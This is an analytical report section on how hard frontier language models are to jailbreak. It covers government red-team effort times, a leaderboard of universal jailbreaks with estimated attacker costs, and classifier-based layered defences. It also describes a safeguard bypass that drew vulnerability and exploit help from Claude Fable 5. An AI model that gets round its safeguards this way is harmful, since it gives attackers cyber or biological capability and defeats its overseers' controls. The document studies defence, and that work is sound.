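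The failure seems partly due to a lack of effort, since DeepSeek had apparently not trained the new model against a jailbreak that was already public. But training against that one prompt might not have stopped the other two attacks, just as training against role play did not protect Claude v1.3 from other prompts. Struppek and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

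### The effort needed to jailbreak hosted models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks leading companies' models and reports the weaknesses to them. Xander Davies, who leads its team of attackers, uses the time the team needs to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many harmful requests, as a rough measure of robustness. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break with an attack the team already knew, and the second took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. In December 2025, the UK government said that every system the institute had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

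The time needed to jailbreak a model also varied widely by subject. One model took around five hours to break on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Across providers, times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment in separate filters and extra training. In a public competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust, which agrees with the weak relation between size and safety in academic studies.

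In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The topic may differ from that of the seven-hour result, and attackers' tools have improved too, so the similar times do not show that safeguards have stopped improving. In February 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

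The number of hours experts need to jailbreak a model depends on the experts' skill, so FAR.AI tried to compare models under identical conditions. In July 2026 its *AI Security Leaderboard* tested four companies' flagship models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of five areas of harm. The last column below gives an estimate of what an attacker would spend to find a universal combination by random search.

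| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The zeros do not rule out universal jailbreaks. If 0.3 per cent of all such combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time. The *AI Security Leaderboard* also left out attacks that use the target's replies to search for a working prompt. These attacks are more expensive but can be especially effective against strong defences.

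The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because the leaderboard's automatic judge missed almost a quarter of real jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only about 76 per cent, barely above the threshold for counting as universal. In biology, where the judge missed a third, the same attack would score 67 per cent and fall below the threshold.

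The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. The judge's errors make the zero uncertain, but the same judge found the ten for Grok 4.3. The most likely explanation is that the developer worked on biology in particular, which is the pattern Davies describes.

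### Filters that check requests and answers

The best-defended services place classifiers around the chat model. These are smaller AI systems that estimate whether the request, the answer or both belong to a forbidden category. If a classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the service stops the answer or sends the request to a weaker model. A jailbreak must then get the chat model to help while keeping the classifier's score below the threshold.

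If 10 per cent of attacks succeeded against the chat model and the classifier missed 5 per cent of the resulting exchanges, only 0.5 per cent of attacks would get through, provided the failures were independent. Attackers try to undermine that independence by looking for prompts that defeat both the model and the classifier.

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, they reduced the jailbreak success rate to 4.4 per cent. People in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, still found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and, as Anthropic later reported, raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

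The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves computation by checking in two stages. A cheap classifier sees everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two checks and $f$ is the share of exchanges that go on to the second. For example, if the first check costs 1 per cent as much as the second and passes on 1.5 per cent of exchanges, the average is 2.5 per cent of the cost of running the expensive check every time. That is a 40-fold saving, the same as the paper reports for its own design. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because the second will correct most of them, but a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second stage.

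The system also uses linear probes on the chat model's activations, which may indicate harm even when the model does not refuse. Such probes make the filter less separate from the model it protects.

Anthropic says the new system adds about 1 per cent to the computing required. The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of attacks nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a demanding definition of success, since an attack that got seven full answers would not count.

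When harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the rest. Among a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still doesn't reach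 anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic at first blocked almost everything. After two months it retrained the classifier. This cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

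The wide margins seem to have helped. SC Media, citing the model's system card, reported that a public bug bounty with about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones that worked only on simpler tasks. One outside tester tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on harmful cybersecurity requests, and none worked. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test before the release.

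*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives a less favourable count. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI, found that 11 jailbreaks from its existing collection worked on Fable 5 immediately, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Testing ended early, so 11 is a minimum. The two results may be compatible, since the classifiers cover only certain topics and the tests may have used different requests and standards of success. Both indicate that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors.

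Testing ended early because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its release. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic said that weaker models could produce the same results. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access returned on 1 July.

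### Two readings of layered defence

Layered defence is arguably enough in practice. A service does not need a perfect model if attacks require substantial resources, work only in narrow cases and are likely to attract attention before they spread. Hosted providers can also repair weaknesses after deployment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, although they do not consider current safeguards robust.

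FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class for which defences already exist, and concludes that "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, had worked on robustness for a decade and was until recently fairly pessimistic about effective defences against misuse, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview.

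This reading has limits. Anyone refused by a well-defended service can try a weaker one or download an open model, which they can run without a provider's filter. The strongest protection covers only a few subjects. The defences that worked in July had faced a fixed set of attacks, and many research defences that did well at first have been broken by attacks designed specifically for them.

The filters can also be read as an admission that the model itself is not robust. Anthropic's own statements give this reading some support. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks did not appear to be possible at present for any provider. It had a commercial interest in saying so while a jailbreak was keeping its product off the market, but it had made much the same point at launch. SecurityWeek reported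 that when a researcher later claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company replied that getting past the model's refusals does not disable its separate safeguards.

Claude Mythos 5 provides stronger evidence. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement. If the two products share their parameters, then whatever stops Fable 5 from doing a cybersecurity task that Mythos 5 will do must lie outside those parameters. Fable 5's good results in this area are therefore weak evidence of how well safety tuning works.

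Still, a company may rely on filters even if it has not found that better training fails. Anthropic could train and deploy a new classifier within weeks, while retraining a flagship model would presumably take longer and might change its other behaviour. Separate filters also let a company offer one model to different customers under different rules. The theorem that no outside filter can work for every model and every kind of harm is also consistent with both readings, since a practical defence only needs to cover particular models and harms.

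The gap between $58 and more than $14,000 shows that services built on language models can differ enormously in how easily they can be jailbroken. But the probability claim allows for protection outside the model, so the success of filters is not evidence against it. These tests also cannot distinguish between the objective claim and the data-and-effort claim, because companies do not publish enough about their training. A company could measure how much protection comes from filters and how much from safety tuning by running the same attacks on its model with the filters on and off, before and after a change in the tuning.

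DeepSeek-V4-Pro's failure is easier to connect to training, since whatever filters the service had did not stop the attacks. It shows that tuning can produce a model that scores perfectly on plain requests but barely resists a prompt that was already public. The test does not show whether DeepSeek could have done much better with the same objective, because it did not vary the company's training data or effort.
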